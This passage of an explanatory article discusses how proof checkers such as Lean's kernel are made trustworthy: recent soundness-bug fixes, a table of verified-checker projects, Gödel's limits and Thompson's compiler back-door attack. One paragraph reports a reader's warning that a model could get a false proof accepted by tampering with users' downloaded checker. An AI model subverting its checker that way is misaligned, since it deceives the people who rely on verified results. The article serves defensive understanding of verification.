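Lean's developers kept nested types in the kernel and strengthened the code around them. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 kernel changes (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, one fixes a possible soundness bug, and the rest add precautions or small improvements. Two of the five bugs, including the one behind the Collatz file, could allow a false proof to pass Comparator unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. The developers fixed both within two weeks of Gopinathan's report.

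They also promised more testing and more support for independent checkers. A Hacker News reader quotes a statement that nanoda "is tracked daily", which would shorten the time an old bug remains usable. The same reader warns that tampering with the copy of the checker that users download might be an easier way for a model to get a proof accepted than finding a soundness bug in the checker. Frequent updates fix known bugs, but they also make users depend more on whoever delivers the updates.

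### Proving the checker correct

Tests and extra precautions catch the mistakes that somebody anticipates. A proof that the checker is sound would rule out the others, and people were working on such proofs by 2012. When Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list about soundness that year, Kumar pointed to Harrison's work on HOL Light and to Jitawa, a prover verified in HOL. The table compares four later projects.

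| Project | What the proof covers | Down to which level | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Every theorem from a kernel based on HOL Light's is true in a set-theoretic model | Machine code | The HOL4 prover used for the proof, the set theory it assumes, the operating system and the hardware |
| MetaRocq | A type checker for much of Rocq's language accepts only correctly typed terms | A program written in Rocq | An assumption that calculations on typed terms always end, some language features, and compilation |
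| Lean4lean | Unfinished: the aim is to show that the checker follows Lean's typing rules | A program written in Lean | Nested types so far, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Isabelle proof checker (Simon Roßkopf and Tobias Nipkow) | The checker follows the rules of Isabelle's basic logic | A program from which Isabelle generates ML code | The consistency of the logic, the code generator and the ML compiler |

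Candle's proof extends the furthest, down to machine code. Its developers define in set theory what it means for a formula of higher-order logic to be true. They then prove that the inference rules lead only to true formulas, that the kernel's functions follow those rules, and that the CakeML compiler preserves the kernel's behaviour when it produces machine code. If a programmer left out a necessary check, the proof that the functions follow the rules would fail.

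By contrast, the Isabelle proof checker could be perfectly correct and still accept a proof of False if the rules themselves were inconsistent.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, nested types are among the last parts of lean4lean that still need formalising. Lean's handling of these types is what went wrong in July. As with CompCert and lean-zip, the bug was in a part without a proof.

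### What Gödel and Thompson leave to trust

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. We therefore can't fully verify a prover using only its own logic. Even a proof of consistency in that logic would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

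The projects above avoid this problem by assuming something extra. Candle's developers assume a set theory stronger than the logic they are checking, and MetaRocq's assume that calculations end. Harrison's proofs about HOL Light needed either an extra axiom or a weaker version of the logic. He argues in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that they are still reassuring, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such a bug leads to a contradiction in the weaker logic too. He admits that a soundness bug in HOL Light could make his own theorems false, but the bug would have to affect his particular proofs, which is much less likely than a bug existing somewhere.

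Gödel's theorem also doesn't prevent a proof from ruling out bugs like the July one. That bug was a forgotten type check, an ordinary programming mistake, and a proof can exclude such a mistake even if it relies on an extra axiom about infinite sets.

Ken Thompson described a different obstacle in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. He altered it again to recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. He could then restore the original source. Anyone who read that source would find nothing wrong, but a compiler built from it using the altered compiler would still insert the back door, as would every later version built the same way.

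A compiler like this could turn a correct kernel into one that accepts a chosen false statement. Neither reading the kernel's source code nor proving it correct would reveal this. Candle is better protected than most, because its theorem is about the machine code that runs. Relying on that theorem still requires trusting HOL4, which checked it and itself depends on an ML compiler.

Lean4lean is more exposed because it depends on Lean's own compiler and runtime. Even a completely verified lean4lean would have run on the same buggy runtime as lean-zip.

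Checkers written in different languages make Thompson's attack harder, because an attacker would have to corrupt several compilers. But two languages can share a compiler. LLVM can compile both Lean's official kernel, which is written in C++, and nanoda, which is written in Rust.
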